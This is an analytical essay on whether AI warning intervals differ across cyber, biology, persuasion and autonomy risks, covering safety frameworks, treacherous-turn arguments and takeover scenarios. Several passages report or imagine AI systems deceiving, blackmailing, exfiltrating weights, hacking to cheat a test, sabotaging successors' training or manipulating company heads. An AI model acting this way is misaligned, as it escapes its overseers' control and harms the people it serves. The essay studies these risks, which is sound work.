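# Do warning intervals differ between AI risk domains such as cyber, biology, persuasion and autonomy?

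## What a warning interval is and which dangers are being compared

A warning interval is the time between the first visible sign that artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming dangerous in some field and the point at which people can no longer contain the danger. Its length determines how long a government or company can safely wait for evidence. If the interval is several years, it may be enough to watch closely and act on the first bad sign, but if it is a few weeks, safeguards have to be in place before that sign appears.

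Four risk domains come up most often: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, and autonomous operation, in which AI systems pursue tasks on their own, possibly against their operators' wishes. There is no obvious reason for the interval to be the same in all four. Malicious code can spread around the world on the day someone writes it, whereas a pathogen takes laboratory work and a lie has an effect only if people believe it. If the intervals do differ, it also matters whether the first interval to end determines the outcome in the other domains.

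The older name for the visible sign is a "warning shot", from the naval practice of firing across another ship's bow. In AI writing, the phrase seems to have caught on largely through people who denied there would be any warning shots. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, whose work shaped early thinking about AI risk, argued that a capable system with bad aims would behave well until it was strong enough to win (Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn"). Later writers in online AI safety forums doubted this. Developers now retrain and replace their models every few months, and the models are very good at some things and very bad at others, so a clumsy attempt that fails in public looks more likely than it once did. These writers never agreed on how serious an event must be to count as a warning shot. Some would count catching a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the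 trained model) to an outside computer, while others count only a disaster that kills many people.

### The two thresholds

The warning interval in a domain is the time AI takes to get from the *opening threshold* to the *closing threshold*. The opening threshold is the level of ability at which dangerous behaviour first becomes visible. The closing threshold is the level at which people could no longer contain the harm with the defences they have at that time. A "warning event", which is a broader term than "warning shot", is any observed act or test result that shows AI causing, attempting or enabling harm while people can still contain that harm.

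Cyberattack is the most concrete example. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names two signs of growing risk. The first is that OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. The second is early evidence from testing that a model called Astra might meet the level of cyber ability that OpenAI labels Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. Critical is probably not the closing threshold, because OpenAI has since placed Astra at that level and prepared to release it under stronger safeguards, which suggests that it considers the risk containable. The closing threshold for cyberattack is presumably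 higher, at the point where attacks arrive faster than defenders can patch flaws and restore systems.

In biology, the first sign is more likely to come from a trial than from an attack. For example, a trial might find that students with an AI model can complete laboratory steps that students with only a search engine cannot. This difference is called uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two levels for biology that roughly correspond to an early and a late alarm. At the lower level, a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm. At the upper level, the expected harm is severe. The closing threshold would come when enough people could make and release an agent that vaccines, surveillance and quarantine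 could not catch up with.

For persuasion, a warning event might be an experiment in which talking with a model changes people's beliefs about an election or a medical decision far more than a human persuader could. Google added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in 2025, and its new tests involve human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The closing threshold is much harder to place in this domain. One candidate is the point at which the people who would have to correct the damage have been persuaded not to.

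For autonomy, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* already provides a scale. It borrows a method from intelligence agencies that separates an *indicator* (a behaviour that would signal trouble) from an *indication* (documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring). A model copying its weights to an external server during a controlled test would be an indication, and the institute lists this among the things AI systems have already done. The scale starts at 0, with no indicators observed. At level 1 the behaviour appears only in research, at level 2 it appears in isolated incidents after deployment, and at level 5 control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer work. Level 1 is close to an opening threshold, and by level 5 the closing threshold has passed. The fit is imperfect because most of the scale records where and how often a behaviour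 occurs. The rating could rise several levels if a company deployed the same model more widely, even if the model became no more capable.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that ability in a domain doubles at a steady rate. It starts at the opening level, and after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power (*t* ÷ doubling time). Setting the result equal to the closing level and solving for *t* gives the interval:

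**warning interval = doubling time × log₂(closing level ÷ opening level)**

The logarithm simply counts how many doublings separate the two thresholds. The numbers below are invented and describe no real domain.

| Invented domain | Closing level ÷ opening level | Doublings | Doubling time | Warning interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 6 | 4 months | 24 months |
| B | 8 | 3 | 8 months | 24 months |
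| C | 8 | 3 | 4 months | 12 months |
| D | 64 | 6 | 8 months | 48 months |

Domains A and B both give two years of warning, because progress is faster in A but its thresholds are farther apart. Someone who looked only at speed would worry more about A than B, and looking only at the distance between thresholds would lead to the opposite mistake.

However, A and B are sensitive to different errors. If analysts have set the closing level too high by a factor of two, A loses four months and B loses eight. If each doubling takes one month less than they thought, A loses six months and B loses three. If the closing level is no higher than the opening level, the formula gives zero or less, which matches Yudkowsky and Bostrom's picture, in which no one sees the danger until it is too late to contain it.

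The formula requires a scale on which ability can double. A percentage score on a test doesn't work, since a model at 60% has no room to double. The usual choice is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A horizon can double repeatedly, from one hour to two to four. This measure suits hacking and autonomous work reasonably well, but it is hard to find an equivalent for persuasion. The formula also treats the closing level as fixed, although defenders can raise it.

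A model can also become more capable after release, through scaffolding or fine-tuning. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or helper agents. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen task or dataset. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, so the developer can't control who does either. Google tries to account for some of this by testing its models with the scaffolding that others are likely to build.

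A warning interval helps only if it is longer than the delay in noticing the warning event plus the time needed to respond, so even a long interval can be useless. If noticing took five months and responding took ten (both invented figures), domains A and B would have nine months to spare, while C's interval would end three months before the response was ready.

Part of the delay in noticing comes from the gap between tests. In October 2024 the AI developer Anthropic lengthened the gap between its evaluations from three months to six, because rushing made the tests worse. That is a fair reason, but at a four-month doubling time, six months is one and a half doublings. Anthropic's earlier policy had also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin of about 2.6 doublings in scale, but the company conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Google handles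 the same problem with "alert thresholds", which are meant to trigger when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may move a threshold or test more often if faster progress has reduced the margin.

### Misuse and loss of control

Each domain can contain two dangers, misuse and loss of control, and their warning intervals may differ. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI. The Institute for Security and Technology defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. A model may use the same skill to help a gang break into a hospital network, which is misuse, or to break out of its own test environment, which is an early step towards loss of control.

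Warning intervals differ partly because some dangers can begin before a model leaves the company that developed it. Apart from insiders at the developer, criminals can't use a model until the company releases it or somebody steals it, but loss of control can begin while the model is still running only inside the company. The companies' safety frameworks reflect this difference. Google requires safeguards against misuse before external release, but for misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) it also considers high-risk internal use. According to the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High level of cyber ability at OpenAI triggers misuse safeguards for external release and, probably, misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise places the near-term danger of sabotage mostly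 within AI companies, where a system might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

The other reason is motive. Many people would misuse a powerful hacking tool, so misuse requires almost nothing beyond ability and access. Loss of control also requires an AI with a tendency to act against its operators, which training may or may not produce. The warning interval for misuse could therefore close first in a domain where capable models are cheap, widely available and perfectly obedient. The interval for loss of control could close first where a developer gives an unreleased model broad access for months. The remedies also differ, because banning a criminal's account does not restrain a model inside the company, and making a model obedient does not stop criminals from using it.

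The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters more in some domains than in others. Both dangers apply to cyberattacks. Google treats biological and chemical weapons purely as a matter of misuse. Persuasion can be misuse, as in a propaganda campaign, but the institute's list of loss-of-control indicators also includes a system manipulating its own operators.

### Safety frameworks and the domains they track

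Most published thresholds come from safety frameworks, which are policies developers publish to tie safeguards to stated levels of dangerous ability. Anthropic released its first version in September 2023 and describes the principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level, stricter safeguards follow. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version also included a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's commitment to the safeguards has since become weaker. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

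*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares tying safeguards to the risk of harm with tying them to an AI system's capabilities. A risk threshold would state, for example, that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries already use such thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk thresholds are more principled, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then deciding mainly on capability. A closing threshold has the same difficulty because it restates a claim about harm as a level of capability, so it can be no more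 precise than the underlying estimate of harm.

The risks listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI come closest to the four domains compared here. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. Providers who follow that chapter must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

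The companies' own lists differ more. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The original version also tracked persuasion and model autonomy. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that persuasion is no longer a tracked category and that self-replication and resistance to shutdown were put on a list of research topics. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". This criterion nearly selects for short warning intervals, and a slow-building harm such as mass persuasion is unlikely to meet it. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. The list of tracked categories may change again, since OpenAI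 was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Google's misuse list has three entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation, which it marks as exploratory. In the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) made autonomy a separate domain. The 2026 version instead has a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness", which a model reaches when Google can no longer rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses one by significantly helping people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree. It crosses the other by replacing the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to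 develop something new. Another Anthropic threshold covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

All three companies also track AI's ability to do AI research, which is not one of the four domains. This ability affects the formula's doubling time in every domain at once. One of Anthropic's tests for this threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. If that sped up every dangerous skill equally, each doubling time would halve, and the invented domains A and B would have warning intervals of twelve months instead of twenty-four.

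## The case that dangerous abilities arrive together and the case that they arrive one by one

Warning intervals can differ in length but end at the same time. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI systems first show dangerous hacking ability in 2025 and first give real help with pathogens in 2027, and that in 2028 one new system makes both dangers impossible to contain. The warning interval would be three years for hacking and one year for biology. Some writers expect something like this because they think the danger comes from a general ability to solve problems, which works as well on viruses as on computer networks. Others think each danger also requires particular skills, materials and access. They expect the intervals to end years apart, so that problems in the earlier fields provide warning of problems in the later ones.

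### One ability behind every danger

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have made most of the case that the abilities arrive together. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt frontier AI development. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he describes a "sharp left turn" he expects, in which some team builds a system that performs so well in situations unlike its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and can threaten the whole world more or less alone. It probably won't need explicit training for its most skilled feats. Soares also predicts that whatever had kept the system obedient will fail at about the same time, so the system would gain the ability to do damage and the tendency to do it together.

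The main evidence that dangerous abilities arrive together is the human brain. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) notes that evolution never selected people for astrophysics or category theory, yet the same brain turned out to be good at both and at the rest of science. Soares adds that humans with machines could travel far faster and higher, and carry far more, than the trend for other animals would predict. If thinking were a set of unrelated skills, evolution should have had to find each one separately.

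Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that abilities arrive together because a fairly simple core structure underlies all complicated thinking that works. Soares expects training to find this structure because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Yudkowsky also points out that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, which is easy to accept because the two tasks are nearly the same. Hacking and virology are far less alike, and to show that ability carries over between tasks that different, the argument relies on a single example, humans. Some critics think culture accounts for most of the human leap in ability. If they are right, AI systems may have no similar leap ahead of them, since they learn from human culture from the start.

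MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) considers an AI that learns only medical facts. It argues that those facts are "shadows cast by a larger world", so a system that kept getting better at medicine would eventually start to reason about that world, including the people in it. But MIRI guesses that programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory make a system dangerous sooner than medicine does. It can even imagine a carefully filtered medical AI that finds cures for cancer before showing any warning sign, although it trusts almost nobody to run such a project. On this account, dangerous abilities could in principle arrive separately, but they arrive together partly because developers train a single model on nearly everything.

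### Smooth progress and sudden results

AI progress has looked fairly steady, which is the obvious objection to this view. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, have followed a roughly exponential curve. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), replies with the example of a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction in a lump of uranium dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one new neutron, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one. The physics is the same in both cases, and adding a little uranium is enough to cross the threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that intelligence crossed a similar threshold, since a human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times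 larger.

Abilities in several fields could jump at once if they shared a bottleneck. A system might improve steadily at hacking, laboratory planning and manipulation but lack something it needed to make full use of them, perhaps long-term memory. When developers added it, all three abilities would jump together. The formula for the warning interval would then be unreliable, because it assumes a steady doubling time. A system three doublings short of the closing threshold in one field and five short in another (invented figures again) might reach both thresholds in a single release.

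The case that dangerous abilities arrive together combines three claims that can be true separately: abilities carry over to many fields, they do so at the same time, and they do so in a jump. A system could become good at every field together over ten years, or at one field after another. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their argument for human extinction doesn't depend on a fast jump, only on AI systems eventually surpassing people. Their case against relying on warnings is weaker if progress is slow, because there is more time in which something could visibly go wrong.

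They also have to explain why today's models are so uneven. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, another part of the supplement, they guessed in August 2025 that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, was still less general at reasoning than a human child, perhaps because it had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns where a child would use deeper ones. If so, the unevenness would show only that models had not yet reached the ability that matters. Models have advanced since then, but the reasoning could be defended against almost any result, since a critic who points to a weak spot can always be told that the general ability has yet to arrive.

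Soares saw this problem. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might watching systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. But he couldn't specify those levels in advance, which gives a government very little to measure. He also admitted that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. A review at Lawfare, a law and security site, lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions the book leaves unsettled, and any useful warning would have to come in that period.

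*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* goes further, arguing that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, so no system could be a genius engineer without also being a genius schemer. The essay says it does not speak for Yudkowsky or Soares, who describe AI as perhaps halfway between being clearly dumber than humans and being hard to compare with them.

### Why the early warnings might mislead

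Yudkowsky and Soares think AI disasters may happen, but they expect weaker systems to cause the ones that people survive. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write in *Will there be warning shots?*. They also don't expect damage to grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

People could therefore draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weaker system. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might respond that the real danger was always bad people, and that they must quickly build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had first needed a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, the companies might conclude that models should be smarter and more aware of their situation.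 Both responses address misuse but would probably bring loss of control closer.

They think small warnings have already failed, though less visibly. By 2025 researchers had seen models lie, resort to blackmail in tests and try to escape from laboratory servers, but the general reaction was indifference. Each case was easy to dismiss because the model misbehaved in only a small fraction of runs or the researchers had contrived the situation. MIRI adds that developers usually respond to bad behaviour by trying one fix after another until they no longer see it. That process favours models that hide the behaviour, so warnings could become rarer while the danger grows.

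### Separate skills, materials and access

Carter Musheno makes the opposite case in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Musheno writes that models "do not evenly become more dangerous across domains" as they become more intelligent, because danger also depends on who is using the model, what they already have and what stands in their way.

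Cyberattack abilities come first for two reasons. A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so a model can work directly with code, terminals and networks without anyone carrying out physical steps. Training also favours skills that developers can check easily. A computer can run code and immediately test whether it works, which lets a model practise an enormous number of times. Checking a laboratory procedure requires growing the cells, and there is no quick automatic test of whether a propaganda campaign changed an election. If this explanation is right, the order depends partly on how developers train models, and cheap, reliable automated laboratories could narrow the gap between cyber and biology.

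The biological results that Musheno collects show how large the gap between knowledge and practice can be. In one study, people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a live virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a series of bench steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for newer ones. In August 2026, researchers reported using AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. The project required expert staff, specially fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening.

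For persuasion, a model can write propaganda in any quantity, but it still needs an audience that trusts it and a platform that will carry its messages. Nuclear weapons, which Musheno also discusses, are the extreme case, because advice can't supply enriched uranium.

The obstacles also depend on who faces them. Musheno describes each actor as standing on a partly built ladder, to which AI adds some of the missing rungs. A state laboratory already has the equipment and staff that a novice lacks, so the same model may bring the laboratory much closer to a weapon. The warning interval in one field could therefore be short for threats from governments and long for threats from everybody else.

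Autonomy fits this scheme less well. Musheno observes that OpenAI's models carried out much of the Hugging Face break-in by themselves, to cheat on a test. Dangerous hacking and dangerous autonomy appeared in the same event, which gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares. However, both abilities operate entirely on computers, where Musheno would also expect the fewest obstacles.

The forum writers who doubt Bostrom's treacherous turn, partly because models' abilities are so uneven, also give a reason a model might act before it was strong enough to win. If a model had aims of its own and expected its developers to train them away within months, it might try to seize a laboratory's computers despite poor odds. If it were confident of passing its aims on to its successor, it might wait instead. These writers consider warnings from such early attempts plausible rather than likely, and expect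 many of them to be ambiguous.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophical paper, gives some support to both sides. It rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that a system has more or less of. Excellent results on one kind of task, such as hacking, therefore don't justify assuming broad ability elsewhere. But obvious blunders don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence either, so they are no reason for reassurance.

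Yudkowsky's best answer on materials and access is that a capable enough system can get other people to supply them. In his usual scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the results. The scenario ends with microscopic machines killing everyone, but his answer doesn't depend on that. A system skilled at hacking and persuasion could gain access to a laboratory, and then biology would not be a separate field. Work in biology would still be slow, because roughly 95 per cent of the virus designs that the researchers tested in 2026 failed, and they had to build each one to find out. Greater intelligence might greatly reduce the number of failures, but it is hard to see how it would remove the need for experiments.

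### The questions that divide them

Both sides could be right at different times. Musheno describes the models of 2026, while Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about systems that don't exist yet. Dangerous abilities might arrive one by one for several years, then arrive together once a developer finds a missing piece.

1. **Does losing control in one field decide what happens in the others?** If every field closes at once, this hardly matters. If cyber closes years before biology, it matters a great deal.
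2. **Does one general ability drive all the dangerous skills?** Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but developers also train many skills at the same time.
3. **In what order have models crossed the thresholds since 2025, and how far apart?** Musheno's account predicts a clear lead for cyber. Very small gaps would count against it.
4. **Does harm begin at a sharp line or grow by degrees?** The chain-reaction comparison requires a line. A field in which harm builds up gradually gives people more chances to react.
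5. **Do people notice failed attempts?** Clumsy attempts are useful only if somebody detects them and recognises what they are.
6. **How fast do defences adapt?** Defenders can raise a closing threshold over months or years, but they could do little about a jump that came with a single release.
7. **How much do models gain after release?** Tools or further training could supply a missing piece outside the developer's control, and perhaps in several fields at once.
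8. **Can AI persuasion weaken the response to other dangers?** If it can, persuasion shortens the useful warning in every field, even if its own harms build slowly.
9. **Does a warning in one field bring safeguards in the others?** Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it, and think a warning helps mainly those who have prepared for one.
10. **Can one field serve as an early indicator for the rest?** It can only if the fields are closely enough linked for one to predict another, and far enough apart in time for the prediction to be of use.

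## The case that the first danger to escape control settles the outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Musheno about whether the dangers will arrive together. On a third view, the answer matters less than it seems, because a single danger escaping control could settle the outcome. People would then need enough time in every risk domain, and the shortest warning interval would limit the time they have overall.

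Suppose it takes 18 months to respond to a warning, and the warning intervals are 12 months for cyberattack, 30 for biology and 60 for persuasion (all invented numbers). The response to the cyber danger would arrive six months late, even though the average interval, 34 months, is well above the 18 needed. The 42 spare months in persuasion don't give cyber defenders any more time.

Uncertainty about how long each warning interval will last reduces the expected length of the shortest one. An interval that is equally likely to last 12 or 36 months averages 24. If three such intervals vary independently, the shortest averages only 15 months, because there is a seven in eight chance that at least one lasts just 12. Adding another domain therefore tends to reduce the time available, even if that domain is no more dangerous than the others.

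The shortest interval isn't always the first to end, though. If one field's warnings run from 2027 to 2028 and another's run from 2025 to 2028, the first interval is shorter, but both end in the same year. A government that started preparing for both dangers in 2025 would have three years for each. The shortest interval therefore sets the limit only if people wait for a warning in each field before acting on that field's danger.

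### Abilities that might be enough alone

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter on them, they are strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so the definition already accounts for defenders. For example, an AI that hacked better than any human, but not better than all the world's security teams together, wouldn't qualify.

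The six superpowers only roughly match the four risk domains. Hacking corresponds to cyberattack and social manipulation to persuasion, while biological weapons presumably belong under technology research. Autonomous operation is harder to treat as a separate power, because an AI needs it to use any of the six for its own purposes.

Bostrom thinks an AI with some narrow skills could use them to develop others. One that was very good at AI research, for example, might build its own social skills. In his takeover scenario, the AI improves itself, perhaps until it has all six superpowers, before it makes its treacherous turn. The first superpower matters here mainly because it helps the AI get the rest.

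He also suggests that strength in a few narrow areas could be enough to take over much of the accessible universe. But that claim concerns a patient, unified agent with no opponents, so it doesn't show that an AI with one outstanding skill could defeat a civilisation that fought back. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a more basic doubt about whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that made humans so powerful. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect.

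Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) makes the case for a single decisive danger more directly. "Disjunctive" means that any one of several paths could be enough to cause disaster. In his summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala considers an AI that has only the abilities needed to take over the world. He concentrates on three "crucial capabilities": social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI could be mediocre at everything else and still be dangerous, so the fact that intelligence isn't a single quantity offers little reassurance.

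How skilled an AI would have to be to pose a major risk depends on its surroundings. In biology, for instance, it depends on how good the world's defences are. In some positions an attacker needs no special skill. Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

Sotala also uses a lower standard for disaster than Bostrom, whose "decisive strategic advantage" is enough for complete world domination. Sotala adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. It is much more plausible that one domain could meet this lower standard. In one of his scenarios, several AIs attack despite poor odds because each expects a more capable rival to appear. They do catastrophic damage, but people then contain them, so the first escape doesn't settle the outcome.

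Persuasion could do damage without any such attack. In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) considered what might happen if AI became good at changing minds while still limited in other ways. He imagined chatbots that their owners had retrained to promote an ideology, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and advise the user on what to say next. Such tools could learn from millions of conversations, whereas earlier propagandists had only slow, noisy feedback.

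Kokotajlo labelled the post speculation, and he didn't expect AI to drive the world mad. He thought that progress would probably be gradual, that defences would improve too, and that public reasoning would get somewhat worse. But a society that reasons worse is slower to notice and solve its problems, including those that AI causes. Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, which may come well before any takeover. Persuasion could bring that date forward without causing a recognisable disaster of its own, so the first danger to escape control might be one that few people had noticed.

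### How one advantage could become another

An AI that could only hack would still face people who controlled factories, armies and laboratories. To settle the outcome in every field, it would have to use its one advantage to gain others. Bostrom's list includes possible ways to do this. An AI could use hacking to steal money, hardware and infrastructure, or social manipulation to win support and escape human control.

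One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* argued that an AI outstanding at persuasion could get human AI researchers to help it improve. An AI only as persuasive as an ordinary person could probably do the same if it had plenty of money, which it might get by hacking or from a business. With a basic grasp of the economy, it could also earn money from new technology. The participant thought that none of this would require better than human-level strategy.

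Other participants discussed what would limit it. One imagined a trading AI that acquired a significant share of the world's wealth, and another replied that governments would permanently close the stock markets before tolerating that. Money is useful only while other people accept it, so an AI that took too much might be unable to spend it. Owners can also unplug stolen computers once they discover the theft. However, an AI might need only a modest sum that nobody traced, which would give governments no reason to close the markets.

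Persuasion may be easier to convert into other kinds of power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that an AI wouldn't have to win over the public if it could win over the head of an AI company. Company heads are the most obvious targets. They control computing power, staff and safeguards, and they are likely to think well of something they helped create. Musheno's obstacles to propaganda, the need for a trusting audience and for a platform willing to carry the message, mostly disappear if the audience is one person who already uses the model every day.

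A biological advantage is the hardest to turn into control. A pathogen could kill millions of people, but it brings in no money, computers or helpers, except perhaps through threats. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because it may require safety from every existing and future attack. A biological disaster could therefore be the least reversible of all for its victims and still leave nobody in control.

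The conversion also takes planning. A criminal gang with an excellent hacking model would probably collect a ransom and stop there. An AI acting for itself would have to pursue a plan for months, stay hidden and recover from setbacks. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes an AI that combines communication and social engineering with long-horizon planning. That scenario depends on autonomy as much as persuasion, so it may require capabilities from two domains, although its title suggests only one.

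None of this has to happen quickly. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala noted that an AI could combine different routes to a decisive advantage. It might gain a great deal of power gradually, as companies handed over more of their work, and later find a way to become far more powerful.

### The arithmetic of one danger or several

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the warning intervals in three domains each have a 20% chance of closing before a response arrives. The overall risk depends on how many of them have to close too early for a disaster to happen, and on whether they tend to close together.

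*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, another reference entry on the same forum, defines a risk model as disjunctive if any one domain is enough to cause disaster, and conjunctive if it takes all of them. In a disjunctive model, the chance of disaster is at least as high as the chance in any single domain, while in a conjunctive model it is no higher.

If the domains are independent, the chance that all three stay under control is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, which leaves a 48.8% chance that at least one escapes. The chance that all three escape is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the domains are perfectly correlated, either all three escape or none does, so the chance that at least one escapes and the chance that all three escape are both 20%.

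| Domains that must close for a disaster | Independent | Moving together |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 48.8% | 20% |
| Any two | 10.4% | 20% |
| All three | 0.8% | 20% |

Correlation between domains lowers the risk of disaster if a failure in one domain is enough to cause it, and raises the risk if it takes failures in two or three. This is because correlated failures occur in fewer possible futures, but in those futures every domain fails at once. Real domains probably fall between the two columns, since models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

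Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a single ability lies behind every danger. If losing control in one domain is enough to settle the outcome, that belief oddly implies a lower total risk, as long as the chance in each domain stays at 20%. They would presumably reply that the chance would rise, because a general ability powerful enough to drive every danger would also make each one more likely to escape control. That may be right, but it is a claim about the size of the individual risks, and correlation alone doesn't establish it.

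The choice of safeguards also depends on how many domains must escape control to cause a disaster. If it takes all three, governments could prevent it by perfectly controlling whichever is easiest. If one is enough, perfect control of one domain still leaves a 36% risk of disaster when the other two are independent, and 20% when they move together. Governments would then have to guard every domain at once, which may be harder than guarding each one separately. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* finds that no single strategy is sufficient, and that many risks seem to require contradictory approaches. Measures against terrorists, for example, can encourage surveillance that spreads beyond its original purpose.

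Each 20% figure also combines several steps, all of which must happen for a disaster to occur: an AI must have the ability, somebody or something must use it, defences must fail, and recovery must fail. Four steps with a two in three chance each give about 20%. A sceptic who put each step at one in two would get about 6% per domain, and the chance that at least one of three independent domains escaped control would fall from nearly half to about 18%. Listing more ways for things to go wrong is therefore persuasive only if every step in each of them is plausible.

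### Whether one domain is enough

The dispute is therefore mostly about whether danger in one domain is enough to settle the outcome, and the published arguments are stronger for a catastrophe than for a permanent loss of control. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, models chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control as separate risks. The path for weapons is direct. Somebody uses a capable model to develop an agent, releases it, and causes mass injury and death. That alone could meet Chin's definition of a catastrophe, which includes several million deaths, but it wouldn't by itself give an AI or its user control over anything else.

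*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) makes a similar case for cyberattack, arguing that fully autonomous military hacking agents are a credible path to catastrophe and that both AI risk advocates and military ethicists have given them too little attention. These agents combine hacking with autonomy, so this threat also spans two domains.

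One objection is that people may be able to reverse a cyber or persuasion disaster, since engineers can rebuild a network and people can change their minds. The paper on military agents recommends investing in resilient infrastructure and analogue backups, which makes sense only if preparation can limit the damage. The main reply is that recovery has to happen before an intruder uses the first network to obtain money and computers elsewhere, because restoring that network afterwards won't remove the intruder. Deaths during a long power failure are also permanent. After a persuasion disaster, the people who would have to reverse the change may no longer want to.

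Even so, the objection seems to me to defeat the strongest version of the argument, in which any escape decides everything.

A society that can no longer contain cyberattacks may still be able to contain a pathogen. An escape in one field settles the outcome in others only if the first danger can be converted into dangers there or causes general disorder that weakens control in those fields too.

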